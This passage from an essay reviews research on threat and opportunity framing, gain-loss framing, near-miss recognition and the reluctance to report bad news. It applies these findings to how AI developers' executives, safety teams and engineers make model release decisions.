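A different problem does affect that comparison. The opportunity and threat memos applied the word "high" to different chances, so they differed in more than their labels. A student who reads that a particular chance is high may take this as information about the venture and sensibly choose differently. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of calling the situation an opportunity. Executives' messages usually combine the two as well. A chief executive who calls an early release an opportunity is also likely to imply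 that it will probably go well, and staff who have not seen the test results may treat that as information. Which part of the message influenced them may not matter much for predicting what they will do, but it matters for the remedy, because publishing the actual odds inside the company could correct a mistaken belief but might not remove the label's effect.

### Gains and losses among professionals

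There is much more evidence on gain–loss framing. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, and 72 percent of participants chose the certain one. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble, compared with 28 percent in the first.

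Few later experiments have produced such dramatic results. *Affect and the Framing Effect Within Individuals Over Time* (Seo, Goldfarb and Barrett, 2010) summarizes Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 studies, which found a small to moderate framing effect on average. Of the individual effects, 28 percent were either not significant or opposite to the predicted direction. In many of the studies, the participants were students choosing between small or imaginary payoffs. An executive might reasonably object that she has made more decisions than these students and knows her business better.

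*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) gives the objection little support. Mayiwar ran four experiments in Norway with a total of 1,337 professionals, leaders and other employees, and published his hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Financial advisers at a trade union chose between pension investments. Leaders in a local government organization and a large hospital made decisions about layoffs, a current concern during the COVID-19 pandemic. A more varied group of employees and leaders received a general problem. In all four experiments, people took more risk when the options were described as losses.

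Each participant answered both the gain and the loss version, in random order, so anyone who noticed that the versions matched could have given the same answer twice. People in a release meeting may also hear both versions, if one person speaks of the customers the company will keep and another of the customers it will lose. Mayiwar's results suggest that hearing both versions does not reliably protect decision-makers from framing effects, at least when they hear them one after the other and nobody points out that they are equivalent.

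Mayiwar mainly wanted to know whether people decide differently on someone else's behalf. According to one theory, people feel less emotion when the consequences fall on others, and so think more analytically. He also considered that professionals might be especially careful with other people's interests, because their training and their duty to justify themselves encourage caution. He found no consistent difference in risk-taking between decisions for oneself and decisions for another person, and no sign that the effect of framing depended on who the decision was for. Participants also did not report relying more on analysis or feeling calmer when they decided for others.

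Executives who release a model decide for its users and for people who will never use it. They cannot assume that deciding for others makes them more objective. They may even have a reason to go along with a frame. Mayiwar cites research by Dorison and Heller which found that people trust decision-makers more, and consider them more effective leaders, when the decision-makers' choices change with the framing.

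Mayiwar's experiments still concern gains and losses with stated odds and outcomes. A developer's safety team can rarely put a number on the chance that a model will help someone do serious harm. In an experiment that Gooding reviews, Levin and colleagues left out the probabilities. Participants without them rated the options lower under positive wording, and higher under negative wording, than participants who had complete information. Leaving out the size of the reward did not have these opposite effects. Levin and colleagues thought that people may fill in missing values from past experience. The size of a framing effect in problems with exact odds is therefore a poor guide to its size when the odds are unknown.

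### Mood, and choices with money at stake

A memo about a rival may make staff anxious as well as telling them what they stand to lose. Mittal and Ross (1998), in *The Impact of Positive and Negative Affect and Issue Framing*, considered mood and wording together as influences on how people interpret an issue and how much risk they take. These two outcomes can differ, because optimism about a risk does not always make a person willing to take it. In *Affective influences on risk perceptions and risk intention*, 149 managers from various industries judged business scenarios. Those with a generally positive temperament were more optimistic about uncertainty and about their own involvement, but were no more willing to seek risk. However, temperament is a lasting trait, while a message from the chief executive is more likely to produce a passing mood.

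Seo and colleagues tracked the passing moods of investment club members in New England as they managed an imaginary $10,000 in 12 real but anonymous stocks at market prices. On each of 20 working days, participants saw how their investments were doing, rated their feelings on 16 items such as "satisfied" and "irritated", and then decided what to buy and sell. The analysis covered 101 people and 1,870 daily decisions. A portfolio counted as risky if it held few stocks and those stocks tended to swing more than the market.

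Participants who had fallen behind the market took more risk, as prospect theory predicts. But this tendency weakened or disappeared when they had strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Those who were ahead usually avoided risk, but this tendency disappeared or reversed when they felt good.

Seo and colleagues had predicted this pattern from two effects of mood. Feelings change how likely gains and losses seem, so an investor who is losing and miserable expects further losses and takes fewer risks, while one who is winning and happy expects further gains and takes more. People also try to protect a good mood, so an investor who is cheerful despite her losses avoids gambles that could spoil it.

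If staff at an AI developer react in the same way, an alarming memo about a rival would encourage them to gamble on an early release to avoid losing customers, but the fear it causes would hold them back. A dry statement of the expected losses could then lead to more risk-taking than a frightening one. Good news might also increase risk-taking, because a company that is celebrating its lead over rivals may lose the caution that the lead would otherwise encourage.

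Unlike most of the research, this study involved repeated choices and real money, which makes it a useful check on results from laboratory problems. However, the payment rules make its results harder to interpret. Participants earned between $100 and $1,000, depending on how their results compared with the average of the 12 stocks. Anyone more than about 3 percent below that average received $100, however large the gap, and the largest prizes went to the top three investors. A participant who was far behind could therefore increase her payment by choosing a risky portfolio but could not reduce it, so the payment rules alone gave her a good reason to gamble. A company has a similar incentive if its investors will bear the losses when it fails, or if its products could cause more harm than it could pay for.

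Besides the wording, the study varied participants' results. The researchers counted anyone below the market average as facing a loss and checked whether participants agreed. On days when they were behind, participants saw their performance as bad progress toward their own goal 76 percent of the time, neutral 16 percent, and good 7 percent. Most people evidently adopted the most prominent reference point on the screen. An executive who puts a rival's benchmark scores at the top of every weekly update may have a similar effect without using the word "threat".

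### From a private choice to a series of decisions in a group

An experiment with a single imaginary choice can show that wording alone can change a person's decision, but not how large the change will be for someone who has heard dozens of earlier messages, knows how the last release went, and has to persuade colleagues. Researchers have studied some of these complications separately.

Past results alter the effect of a frame. In a study by Bateman (1986), participants learned whether a project had succeeded or failed so far and whether its chance of future success was 30 or 70 percent, then decided how much to invest in it. After a success, the odds made little difference, with average investment between 11 and 12 on the study's scale in both cases. After a failure, average investment was 9.08 when the odds were poor and 13.56 when they were good, the highest of the four conditions.

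Bateman and Zeithaml (1989) then varied the wording, describing the future as a chance of success or a chance of failure. People invested most when the project had failed so far and the wording stressed success. Staff at an AI developer are in this situation when a release has disappointed and the chief executive writes that the next model is the company's chance to recover. On this evidence, the optimistic message could make them commit more than they would have after a success. Prospect theory alone would not predict this, because it associates positive wording with caution.

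Positive wording does not always have this effect after a failure. Davis and Bobko (1986) told some participants that a job-training programme had placed 39 percent of its trainees in work, and others that it had failed to place 61 percent. Participants who read the negative version kept funding the disappointing programme, as people had in earlier studies, but those who read the positive version did not. The results may differ because Davis and Bobko's wording described the past, while Bateman and Zeithaml's described the future. After reviewing these experiments, Gooding concluded that people are most likely to put more into a failing project if they hear about the failure in negative terms and still have high hopes for what comes next, as in "We lost the last round badly, but we can win this one."

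Framing can also affect agreements between groups. Schurr (1987) had groups negotiate over terms described as either profits or expenses per unit. Groups that saw profits reached less risky agreements. Group negotiation is closer to a release decision than a questionnaire that people complete alone, and the result shows that discussion does not necessarily cancel the effect of framing. But everyone in a group received the same description, whereas a developer's head of sales and head of safety will probably come to a decision with different ones.

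The wording of a question on a group's agenda can frame a choice even when nobody mentions a threat or an opportunity. Huber, Neale and Northcraft (1987) asked students to go through job applicants and decide either whom to accept for an interview or whom to reject. The students who were accepting chose fewer people to interview, but only when the experimenters had drawn attention to the costs of selection. Similarly, a release meeting could ask which test results deserve more investigation or which ones the company can safely ignore. By analogy, the first question would lead the group to investigate fewer results, especially two weeks before a launch, when everybody knows what each extra test costs.

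Procedures might reduce the problem. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people stopped favouring failing projects once the experimenters made the opportunity costs obvious, meaning what the money could have achieved elsewhere. A developer could do the equivalent by comparing in writing what it gives up by waiting with what it gives up by releasing now. According to a theory of accountability that Mayiwar discusses, people who expect to justify their decisions also tend to resist common biases. Executives usually have to explain a release to their board, but they may find it easier to defend a launch like everyone else's than a delay that lost customers.

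Wording may also affect who is involved in a decision. Fredrickson (1985) gave MBA students and experienced executives a business case that described the situation as either a problem or an opportunity. Gooding reports that students who read about a problem made more thorough plans and involved more outsiders than those who read about an opportunity. The executives also noticed the wording, but it made no significant difference to the actions they recommended. Fredrickson suspected that experienced managers are less easily swayed. Gooding thought Fredrickson might have measured the wrong actions, because gain–loss framing affects experts as well as novices. Mayiwar's results have since strengthened Gooding's argument.

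Tjosvold (1984) gave managers cases that described the situation as a crisis, a challenge or a minor issue. Those who read about a crisis were less open to their subordinates' input than those who read about a challenge. Fredrickson's students consulted more widely when they faced a problem, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because a problem can wait while people gather opinions and the word "crisis" implies that it can't. The memo that gives the company two weeks before a competitor takes its customers describes something much closer to a crisis, so it may make managers less open to subordinates such as the engineer with the odd test result.

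## Studies of how real firms responded to threats and opportunities

Researchers can rarely assign threats to real firms at random, but they can see where a company's money went, whether its routines changed and who took part in the decision. In the most influential of these studies, a threat led newspapers to spend money on something new while keeping their old ways of working. Later research suggests that the response also depends on how much control managers think they have.

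### Eight newspapers and the internet

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) is a qualitative, case-by-case comparison of how eight newspapers in four companies responded to the internet. Gilbert sorted what people said using Dutton and Jackson's three attributes. For example, a publisher would be describing a threat if they said that websites would take the paper's classified advertisements no matter what the paper did, because the change is bad, loses the paper money and is out of its control. They would be describing an opportunity if they said that the paper could now reach readers in other cities and had the staff to do it.

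Gilbert wanted to explain why established firms often fail to adapt when a new technology changes how their industry makes money. He divided the failure into resource rigidity, which is a failure to change what the firm invests in, and routine rigidity, which is a failure to change the processes that use the investment. Resource rigidity keeps a newspaper from paying for a website. Even if the newspaper does pay for one, routine rigidity may lead it to run the site like a printed paper.

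Established firms have reasons not to invest in a technology that undermines what they already sell. Their customers and investors want the existing product, and the firms gain less from the new technology than a newcomer would. Gilbert found that a sense of threat overcame this reluctance. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of later research published by the business school ESCP, he considered a sense of threat both necessary and sufficient to overcome it. Managers moved money to the internet when they saw it as a threat, but not when they saw it only as an opportunity.

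The same sense of threat made routines more rigid. Senior people took over decisions, and managers experimented less and relied on the resources they already had. The people who funded the websites knew print and wanted to protect it.

Some of the companies avoided this by setting up the website as a separate unit. They were more likely to do so when people from outside the newspaper business helped decide how to respond. Staff in a separate unit did not have to defend the printed paper's income, so they could treat the internet as an opportunity and try things a newspaper would not normally do. The parent company still saw the internet as a threat, so it kept paying for the unit.

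Gilbert's distinction can help assess how an AI developer responds to a scare about its own models. Suppose the company doubles the safety team's budget, but the release meeting still takes place on the date the product group chose, the same people attend, and they receive the test results the night before. The company has reduced its resource rigidity but not its routine rigidity. A larger budget or headcount for safety is therefore weak evidence that warnings now affect releases. Stronger evidence would be that the safety team received results earlier, or that someone moved a launch date because of them.

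Separation suits an AI developer's safety team less well than it suited a newspaper's web unit. The web unit could launch its own products without persuading the print newsroom to change, but a safety team can't do its main job without influencing releases that other people control. Separation might give its staff more freedom to investigate hazards but less say in how the company responds to them.

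Eight newspapers are also a small sample, and those with the same owner probably shared budgets and messages, so they are not eight independent cases. Gilbert used them to develop a theory, which then needed testing on other firms.

### Bookshops and phone companies

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tested Gilbert's account with data that followed German booksellers and European mobile operators over time. The account did not fit all of the firms. A single scale running from threat to opportunity could not explain what they did, so the researchers split it into two, one for whether managers expected a gain or a loss and one for how much control they thought they had.

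| How managers see the change | Gilbert | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **A loss, with little control** | Spending shifts to the new technology, and routines harden. | Spending stays where it was, which can harden routines further. |
| **A loss, with moderate control** | No separate prediction. | Spending shifts. |
| **A gain, with strong control** | Spending does not shift. | Spending can shift if managers also consider the change especially relevant to the firm. |

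The sharpest disagreement is in the top row. Gilbert's definition of a threat includes a lack of control, yet König and colleagues found that managers facing an imminent loss released money only when they felt moderately in control. Both results could hold if the publishers Gilbert studied felt less helpless than his definition implies. Managers have little reason to spend if they are sure they can do nothing, and may see no need to if they are sure they can cope.

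The two accounts also differ on how routines become rigid. In Gilbert's account, a threat makes more money available and makes routines more rigid at the same time. König and colleagues found that a loss combined with little control could keep money committed to the old business, which could in turn make routines more rigid. In that case, telling people to be more flexible would not help much until the budget changed.

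FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's study and records the outcome as "mixed". That seems fair, because the prospect of loss can lead firms to commit money, as Gilbert said, but only under a condition he did not identify, and other things can too, which he denied. König and colleagues developed the revised theory from the same companies it explains, so it also needs testing on others.

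ESCP's digest advises managers to talk about either gains or losses when persuading people to commit resources, and to manage how much control those people feel they have. This advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the researchers studied how managers saw the change and did not vary what anyone told them. It implies that a chief executive who wants more money for safety testing should describe a loss the company can do something about, such as "We've found a serious hazard, and ten people could contain it by March." Saying "This technology could end in disaster whatever we do" describes a loss with no control, and on this evidence it would release very little money.

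The replication supports Gilbert's finding on separate units and adds an explanation. Staff in a separate unit develop their own identity and a sense of autonomy, which make them see gains and feel in control. If so, the frame depends partly on which unit people work in, and a memo from the chief executive may not be enough to change it.

### Whether opportunities change what firms do

Case studies can show how a response came about, but they are less suited to showing how strong the pattern is across many firms. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber instead used statistics to compare two models. In one, threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions, while in the other, the response also depends on the organization's characteristics. They measured losses and gains of resources separately from losses and gains of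 control.

The study found that threats had the effects earlier research predicted, both on average and in combination with the firm's characteristics. It found neither kind of effect for opportunities. That doesn't prove opportunities have no effect, but it is striking given that the same study detected the effects of threats.

The prediction about opportunities had a weak basis because, as George and colleagues point out, the threat-rigidity thesis does not explicitly cover opportunity. Later scholars inferred that if threatened firms fall back on routine, firms with an opportunity should venture beyond it because they feel in control. Prospect theory does cover gains, but predicts that they make people cautious. A typical opportunity message promises both gain and control, so the two predictions conflict. This conflict could explain why opportunity messages have no clear effect overall.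 It explains less about the 2001 result, because Chattopadhyay and his colleagues separated gains from control and should have been able to see each effect.

A more likely explanation is that firms can ignore an opportunity more easily than a threat. A company can decline to enter a new market and carry on as before, but it can't carry on as before if it ignores the loss of its largest customer. In the experiments by Highhouse and Yüce and by Xie and Wang, every participant had to choose, so an opportunity could influence the choice. In a real firm, managers may never discuss it. Jackson and Dutton's threat bias would add to the difference.

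George and colleagues cite real organizations that acted on opportunities. Cities that stood to gain legitimacy, and the resources that came with it, took the conventional step of copying the civil service rules of more established cities. When market thinking spread through finance, people saw a chance to gain control over their field and did something new by founding professional associations. Both examples fit the theory, but George and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they can't offset a statistical test that found no effect.

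These findings should lower confidence in claims that hopeful messages from executives make a company reckless, and equally in claims that they make it open-minded. If an AI executive's opportunity message does encourage risk-taking, the sense of control it conveys deserves the most attention. Durand (2003), whom George and colleagues cite, found that an illusion of control made firms' forecasts too optimistic. One source of the illusion was heavy spending on resources that managers assumed, without data, had improved the firm's abilities. An AI developer that has spent billions on computing power, or a great deal on safety staff, could similarly overestimate its control over its models.

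### Who takes part when the issue is a crisis

Ashmos and colleagues asked high-ranking executives at 21 companies that worked for the defence industry about their participation in decisions. Far fewer top executives took part when the company labelled an issue a crisis than when it labelled one an opportunity. The size of the gap depended on how the company normally shared information and involved people in decisions. Ashmos and colleagues advise executives to notice the labels they use and to make a special effort to keep sharing information in a crisis.

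The result fits the threat-rigidity thesis's claim that control passes to fewer people, and Tjosvold's experiment, in which managers who read about a crisis were less open to their subordinates. But top-level participation can drop for different reasons. A chief executive and two trusted colleagues may have taken over the decision, as the thesis implies, which at an AI developer would shut out the head of safety. Or the top executives may have handed the crisis to specialists who knew more about it, which might put the head of safety in charge.

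Srivastava's participants seem to have done the opposite, choosing to contact more colleagues when they faced a loss. However, they were looking for information and support about their own jobs and could talk to anyone they liked, whereas the defence executives were taking part in company decisions, where someone chooses whom to invite. A threat may well make employees talk more informally while fewer people are included in decisions. An engineer's worry could then spread quickly among her colleagues without reaching anyone who decides on the release.

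Ashmos and colleagues could not compare the same issue labelled as a crisis and as an opportunity. Crises usually leave less time than opportunities, so participation might have fallen even without the "crisis" label. The practical lesson still applies to AI developers, because a rival's launch shortens the time available whatever the chief executive calls it. A rule that names who must attend a release decision would guard against a drop in participation from either cause.

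### Chief executives who see both

Many issues are both good and bad for a firm, and some leaders see them that way. In *CEO Ambivalence and Responses to Strategic Issues*, Plambeck and Weber (2009) surveyed 104 German chief executives about the European Union's 2004 enlargement, when ten countries joined. For a German manufacturer, enlargement could bring new customers and cheaper suppliers, but also competitors with lower wages. The chief executives rated the event and, in a second wave of the survey, reported how their firms had responded.

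Plambeck and Weber found that firms whose chief executives rated the event as both positive and negative were more likely to act, and took broader, more novel and riskier actions. They had reasoned that a leader who sees both sides searches harder for responses and lets more people take part.

In Plambeck and Weber's survey, leaders with mixed views ran the bolder firms, so AI executives who call their technology both a great benefit and a grave danger won't necessarily run moderate companies. But the risks in the survey were business risks, such as entering an unfamiliar market. A company can take such risks and still be careful about what it releases, and broader participation would give people with safety concerns more chances to raise them.

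Plambeck and Weber (2010), in *When the Glass is Half Full and Half Empty*, analysed a larger survey, of 220 German chief executives, to find out which of them had mixed views about the same enlargement. Mixed views were most common at firms that tried both to get the most from their existing business and to develop new ones, and at firms with a moderate sense of control over their environment. Moderate control was also the condition under which König and colleagues found that an expected loss led firms to commit money. Leaders who feel neither helpless nor invincible may be more likely to take a danger seriously and also believe that acting on it is worthwhile. But the studies measured control in different ways and in different industries, so the match may be a coincidence.

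These surveys recorded what chief executives thought, which may differ from what they told staff. For example, a chief executive with mixed feelings might send staff an entirely positive memo.

### What chief executives write

Researchers who can't survey chief executives sometimes study them by counting words in documents the executives sign. Many of these studies use regulatory focus theory, which distinguishes a promotion focus (concern with gains and growth) from a prevention focus (concern with avoiding losses and meeting obligations). Gamache, McNamara and colleagues (2015), in *Motivated to Acquire?*, measured both in letters to shareholders, counting words such as "achieve", "gain" and "grow" as promotion and words such as "avoid", "protect" and "threat" as prevention. Firms whose chief executives used more promotion language bought more companies and spent more on them, while those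 whose chief executives used more prevention language made fewer and smaller purchases.

Applied to an AI developer, this method would not register what is being protected or achieved. It would count "We must protect our lead" as prevention, although the speaker is urging people to hurry, and "We've achieved a full month of safety testing" as promotion, although the speaker is praising caution. The researchers treat the words as a sign of the chief executive's lasting temperament, not as a description of a particular issue. Shareholder letters also have a different audience from staff memos, and communications staff often help write the letters.

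Buying a company is also not much like releasing a dangerous product, because an acquisition puts the shareholders' money at risk and everyone involved knows it is a gamble. To learn whether leaders' language affects safety, researchers would have to measure it in messages that staff read and compare it with later accidents, recalls or ignored test results.

The effect of temperament may also depend on the level of threat. Adomako, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Environmental Threats to New Ventures*, studied entrepreneurs' bricolage, or making do with whatever resources are at hand. They describe low threat as the condition that enables promotion-focused entrepreneurs to do this. An enthusiastic founder may therefore improvise less once a serious competitor appears, even if the tone of her messages stays the same. They also suggest that prevention-focused entrepreneurs can benefit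 from working with promotion-focused partners, which is a reason to look at a company's whole leadership and not only its most quoted member.

### When trouble causes the threat talk

Firms talk about threats when they are in trouble. In Gooding's experiment with car suppliers, whether managers framed a situation as a threat or an opportunity depended mainly on whether the information they read pointed to a loss or a gain. If a firm uses alarmed language and also makes risky decisions, the trouble it is in may have caused both.

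An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Half of 100 companies are in trouble. Leaders talk about threats at 80 percent of the troubled companies and 20 percent of the healthy ones. Troubled companies rush a launch 60 percent of the time and healthy ones 20 percent, whether or not their leaders talk about threats.

| Companies | Number | Rushed launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat talk, in trouble** | 40 | 24 |
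| **Threat talk, healthy** | 10 | 2 |
| **No threat talk, in trouble** | 10 | 6 |
| **No threat talk, healthy** | 40 | 8 |

Companies that talked about threats rushed 26 of their 50 launches (52 percent), while the others rushed 14 of 50 (28 percent). Threat talk appears to nearly double the rate of rushed launches, although the example assumes it has no effect. The difference disappears if a researcher compares troubled companies only with one another, but that requires a good measure of trouble. Outsiders seldom have one for a private AI company, whose leaders may learn that a rival is about to overtake them months before anyone else does.

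The decision can also come first and shape the words. A chief executive who has already decided to buy a competitor will write to shareholders about growth. Measuring the language first does not rule this out, since people plan large decisions long before they announce them. The two waves of Plambeck and Weber's survey do not rule it out either, because a chief executive who was already planning a bold response to enlargement had reason to think hard about both its benefits and its dangers.

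A better approach is to study a threat that affected some firms for reasons unrelated to their own condition. Asija and Ringov did this in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, using a quasi-natural experiment and data that followed firms over time. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make firms' R&D less dynamic by triggering the rigid responses that Staw and his colleagues described. AI developers face a version of this threat whenever a rival tries to hire their researchers.

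Even this design isolates only the effect of the threat itself, so it can't show whether a leader who described the threat more calmly would have got a different response. To test that, researchers need to compare firms where the same event was described differently. The enlargement surveys come closest, because every firm faced the same event on the same date. But a company near the Polish border had more at stake than one near the French border, and its chief executive's view of enlargement may have reflected that.

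### The 2025 review

DeBode and colleagues reviewed research on threat rigidity in individuals, groups and organizations across many fields. They complain that scholars often neglect the theory's assumptions, which helps explain why the findings are hard to combine. Researchers have applied the theory to different kinds of threat. Gilbert's newspaper publishers faced a new technology, the defence executives faced crises, and Asija and Ringov's firms stood to lose knowledge. Researchers have also measured rigidity in different ways, including unchanged spending, unchanged routines and fewer people involved in decisions. A firm can show one of these without the others, as the newspapers did.

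In their review, DeBode and colleagues call for research on which threats cause rigid responses and on the conditions under which the theory holds. Two strong candidates for these conditions are perceived control, given the replication of Gilbert's study, and a company's usual level of participation, given the results from defence contractors. DeBode and colleagues also ask when rigidity is appropriate. For example, a developer that responds to a rival's launch by rigidly completing its standard safety tests would be doing what many critics of the industry want, at least if those tests suit the new model.

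Finally, they ask for more advanced methods that follow rigidity over time and across levels, from individuals to whole organizations. Most of the studies here look at one level. The surveys covered chief executives, the word counts covered texts that chief executives signed, and Ashmos and colleagues questioned high-ranking executives. None of the studies followed a message from the top of a firm down to an employee with bad news and back up to the decision.

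## Experiments on whether people notice and report problems

A message can lead a company to take more risk without making anyone there more willing to take risks, by changing which problems staff notice and report. In a hypothetical company, 100 planned releases each have one serious fault, and the chief executive delays a release if she hears of its fault. If testers recognize 80 percent of the faults and report 80 percent of those, she hears of 64, and the company releases the other 36 models with their faults. If a memo lowers both rates to 60 percent, she hears of 36, and the company releases 64 faulty models. She applies the same rule in both cases, so a study of her willingness to take risks would find no change.

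Experiments on near misses mainly test whether people recognize a warning. Other experiments, many of them about troubled software projects, test whether people who already know about a fault will report it.

### Near misses that pass for successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager was short of time and had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the success ending, the spacecraft worked. In the near-miss ending, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be at an angle to the sun that let it keep sending data. In the failure ending, the same problem occurred at an unlucky angle and ended the mission.

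Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure. Yet the manager had made the same decisions each time, and the near miss differed from the failure only in the position of the sun. Both students and people who worked on space missions made this mistake.

An AI developer that judges its managers in this way will reward one who cuts the tests short and gets lucky. She may then cut them shorter next time, even if nobody has told her that speed matters more than testing, because, according to Sitkin and Pablo, past results shape a person's willingness to take risks.

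In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They explain this by distinguishing felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, from statistical risk, which is the probability a person would calculate. Near misses lowered felt risk but not necessarily statistical risk. They suggest that people work out statistical risk by following rules, whereas felt risk comes from association, so a situation seems safe if it resembles ones that ended well.

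They also considered whether participants were just learning from experience, as they should under Bayes' rule. What someone should conclude under the rule depends heavily on how they record a near miss. Suppose a restriction on a model is either sound, and fails in 1 run out of 100, or weak, and fails in 1 out of 5. An engineer thinks the two are equally likely and knows that one failure in ten causes harm. In the next run the restriction fails and nobody is harmed. Such a failure is 20 times as likely if the restriction is weak, so she should now be about 95 percent sure that it is. A colleague who records the run only as "no harm" should stay at about 50 percent, because harmless runs are nearly as common with a weak restriction as with a sound one.

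If the engineer did not know how often failures cause harm, a harmless failure would be some evidence that the company's other safeguards work, so feeling safer would be partly reasonable. But people who learn this from a near miss should also lower their estimate of the probability of disaster, and Dillon and Tinsley's participants did not necessarily do so.

Writing down the probability of a serious incident therefore does not prevent people at release meetings from worrying less about it after a lucky escape. A risk report could give the same 5 percent chance before and after, while everyone who reads it has come to feel that 5 percent is nothing to worry about.

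### Two descriptions of one lucky escape

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. It also held among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

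Of all the experiments on threats and opportunities, these come closest to the choice an AI executive faces after an incident. The executive could encourage staff to credit the second restriction by saying, "The model got past one restriction and the next one stopped it." The executive could also present the same event as luck by saying, "The model got past one restriction, and we had switched the next one on only that morning." Both statements can be true, so an executive can make only the first without lying.

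Describing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability may do less than it seems to, however. According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, people who hear a near miss described this way take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss. If so, candour about luck removes a false sense of safety but adds no extra caution, and a company that wants an incident to make staff more careful than before will need to do more than describe it accurately.

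AIHA also observes that safety professionals are almost alone in seeing near misses as warnings, while most other people see them as false alarms. If so, a developer's safety team and product group can read the same incident report and disagree in good faith about whether it is bad news. The executive's description could then determine how everyone who has not seen the test results interprets the incident.

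The scenarios told participants what had nearly gone wrong, which made near misses easier to recognize than they are at work. An engineer who gets one odd result in forty runs doesn't know whether it is a near miss or a fault in the test. If most odd results are test faults, treating each one as a near disaster would waste a lot of time, and colleagues would soon stop listening. The experiments show that people are too reassured by near misses they know about, which is a different mistake from overlooking ambiguous ones.

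### Messages that make people look again

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and NASA staff on how to correct the error. Participants judged near misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability, the project's significance or the organization's aversion to risk.

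The message about significance resembles what executives say when they talk about an opportunity. "Every hospital in the country could rely on this model" presents a gain, but it also implies that a hidden fault would matter, which gives staff a reason to look for one. "We're ahead, so let's stay ahead" gives them no such reason. Optimistic language about a product may therefore make people check it more carefully, at least when it draws attention to those who will depend on it.

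In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), the same researchers and Peter Madsen then examined a database of actual anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. Near-miss reports were more common when the organization had a stronger safety climate, meaning that people understood safety to be a priority, and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor raised reporting by itself, and the two also affected reporting in combination.

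A rise in reports is hard to interpret on its own, since important missions may be more complicated and so have more near misses to report. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments in which people judged outcomes described to them. Safety climate and high stakes also made these participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. The proposed reason is that a safety climate leads observers to pay attention to how an apparently good result came about. An executive could encourage this with little effort by asking, after each successful launch, which safeguards failed and what would have happened with worse luck.

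These studies support a fairly specific kind of message. The NASA results concern the importance of the project itself, whereas a message that a rival will launch in two weeks raises the stakes of being late. None of the studies suggests that staff need to be frightened or supports alarm about a competitor.

The people making the judgements in the laboratory were also observers who had not designed the restriction that failed or promised the board a launch date. The engineer's manager, by contrast, has an interest in calling the run a success and the authority to do so.

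### Bad news on software projects

Recognizing a near miss helps only if the person who recognizes it reports it. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Jeff Smith, Mark Keil and their colleagues later studied it in software projects, where managers had often learned of serious trouble long after the programmers did. They borrowed a sequence of steps from research on whistle-blowing, in which an employee first judges whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether she is responsible for reporting it, and finally whether she is willing to.

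A chief executive's message could interrupt this sequence at any step. After a memo about how well the model is doing, the engineer may decide that one odd run doesn't deserve a report. If the memo mentions a large new safety team, she may think that reporting is their job. Or she may accept that it is her job but stay silent because she fears that raising a problem two weeks before a launch would make her unpopular. Each case needs a different remedy, and a reporting hotline helps only with the last.

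In the experiments, participants usually read about a project in serious trouble, played the role of someone who knew about it, and rated how willing they would be to tell a superior. Tan, Smith, Keil and Montealegre (2003) ran matching experiments in an individualistic and a collectivistic culture. They varied whether the organizational climate favoured or discouraged reporting bad news, and whether the superior could discover the problem independently. Participants were more willing to report in a favourable climate, and less willing when the superior could not discover the problem independently. How much each condition mattered depended on the culture.

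Information asymmetry is severe at a frontier AI developer. An executive can see that a launch is late but usually can't tell from the records of forty test runs which one is strange. Unlike a speech about openness, outside testers and a second internal team reduce this asymmetry, because they make it likely that someone will find a problem even if insiders don't report it. Their value would then include the reports that insiders make because they expect the problem to be found anyway.

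Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) also gave some participants an opportunity to blame an outside party for the problem. This made participants in the United States more willing to report it, but the effect in South Korea was not statistically significant. The researchers linked the difference to how the two cultures think about saving face. If a developer has offices in several countries, the same reporting policy may therefore work better in some than in others.

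If people report more readily when the fault lies elsewhere, as the American result suggests, executives will hear more about suppliers' mistakes than about their own company's. A developer that wants to hear about both has to make it easy to admit an error, for instance by investigating how a safeguard failed before asking who built it.

The climate in these experiments was a description of how an organization treats people who bring bad news, which is separate from how optimistically its leaders talk about a product. A chief executive can talk about curing diseases and thank every tester who delays a launch, while another warns about catastrophe and loses her temper when a test fails. The experiments give a reason to expect fewer reports at the second company, whatever its leader says about the technology. They do not establish that talk of opportunity discourages people from reporting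 bad news, and Pahng and Kang's untested proposal that hope makes people speak up suggests the opposite.

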